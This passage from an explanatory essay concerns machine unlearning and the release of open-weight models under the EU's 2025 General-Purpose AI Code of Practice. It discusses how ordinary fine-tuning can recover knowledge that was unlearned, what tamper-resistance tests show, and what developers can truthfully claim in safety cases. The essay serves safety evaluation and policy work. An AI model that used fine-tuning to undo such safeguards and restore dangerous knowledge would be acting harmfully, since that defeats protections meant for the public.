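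The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. As Özcan and colleagues summarise it, the Code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. For open-weight models, which are hard to monitor after release, it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling downstream users about the risks. The advice to inform users would give a developer that unlearned a subject and then published the weights good reason to warn them that ordinary fine-tuning may bring the subject back.

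Özcan and colleagues also found no commonly accepted standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. One company could therefore withhold an unlearned model as too dangerous while a competitor released a similar model with little testing. The researchers propose that developers publish a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks effectively. On present evidence, unlearning alone would not meet that test for a model with seriously dangerous knowledge.

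### What a developer could truthfully claim

Even claims about filtering sometimes go beyond the evidence. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But in their paper, O'Brien, Casper and others warn that their attacks set only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that different attacks would probably extract more.

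After unlearning, a developer could truthfully say that the model fails most direct questions on a subject, if it reports the tests and the scores. It could also say how many fine-tuning steps it took to recover the knowledge, if it describes the data used, tried a range of learning rates and reported the fastest recovery. It could not say that the weights no longer contain the knowledge, because the tests that could support this claim, such as Deeb and Roger's, have mostly shown that the knowledge remains.

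The distinction matters in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind of safety case rests on inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even if someone tried to make it. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier argument that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence of inability, for closed models as well as open ones. Unlearned models generally fail tests of this resistance. A company that applies unlearning to a hosted model would therefore have to base its case on the whole service, including unlearning, classifiers, monitoring and the security of the weights.

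A developer that sells fine-tuning would also have to report the model's score after fine-tuning on unrelated text. If it published only the scores before and after unlearning, it would leave out the one its fine-tuning customers most need.
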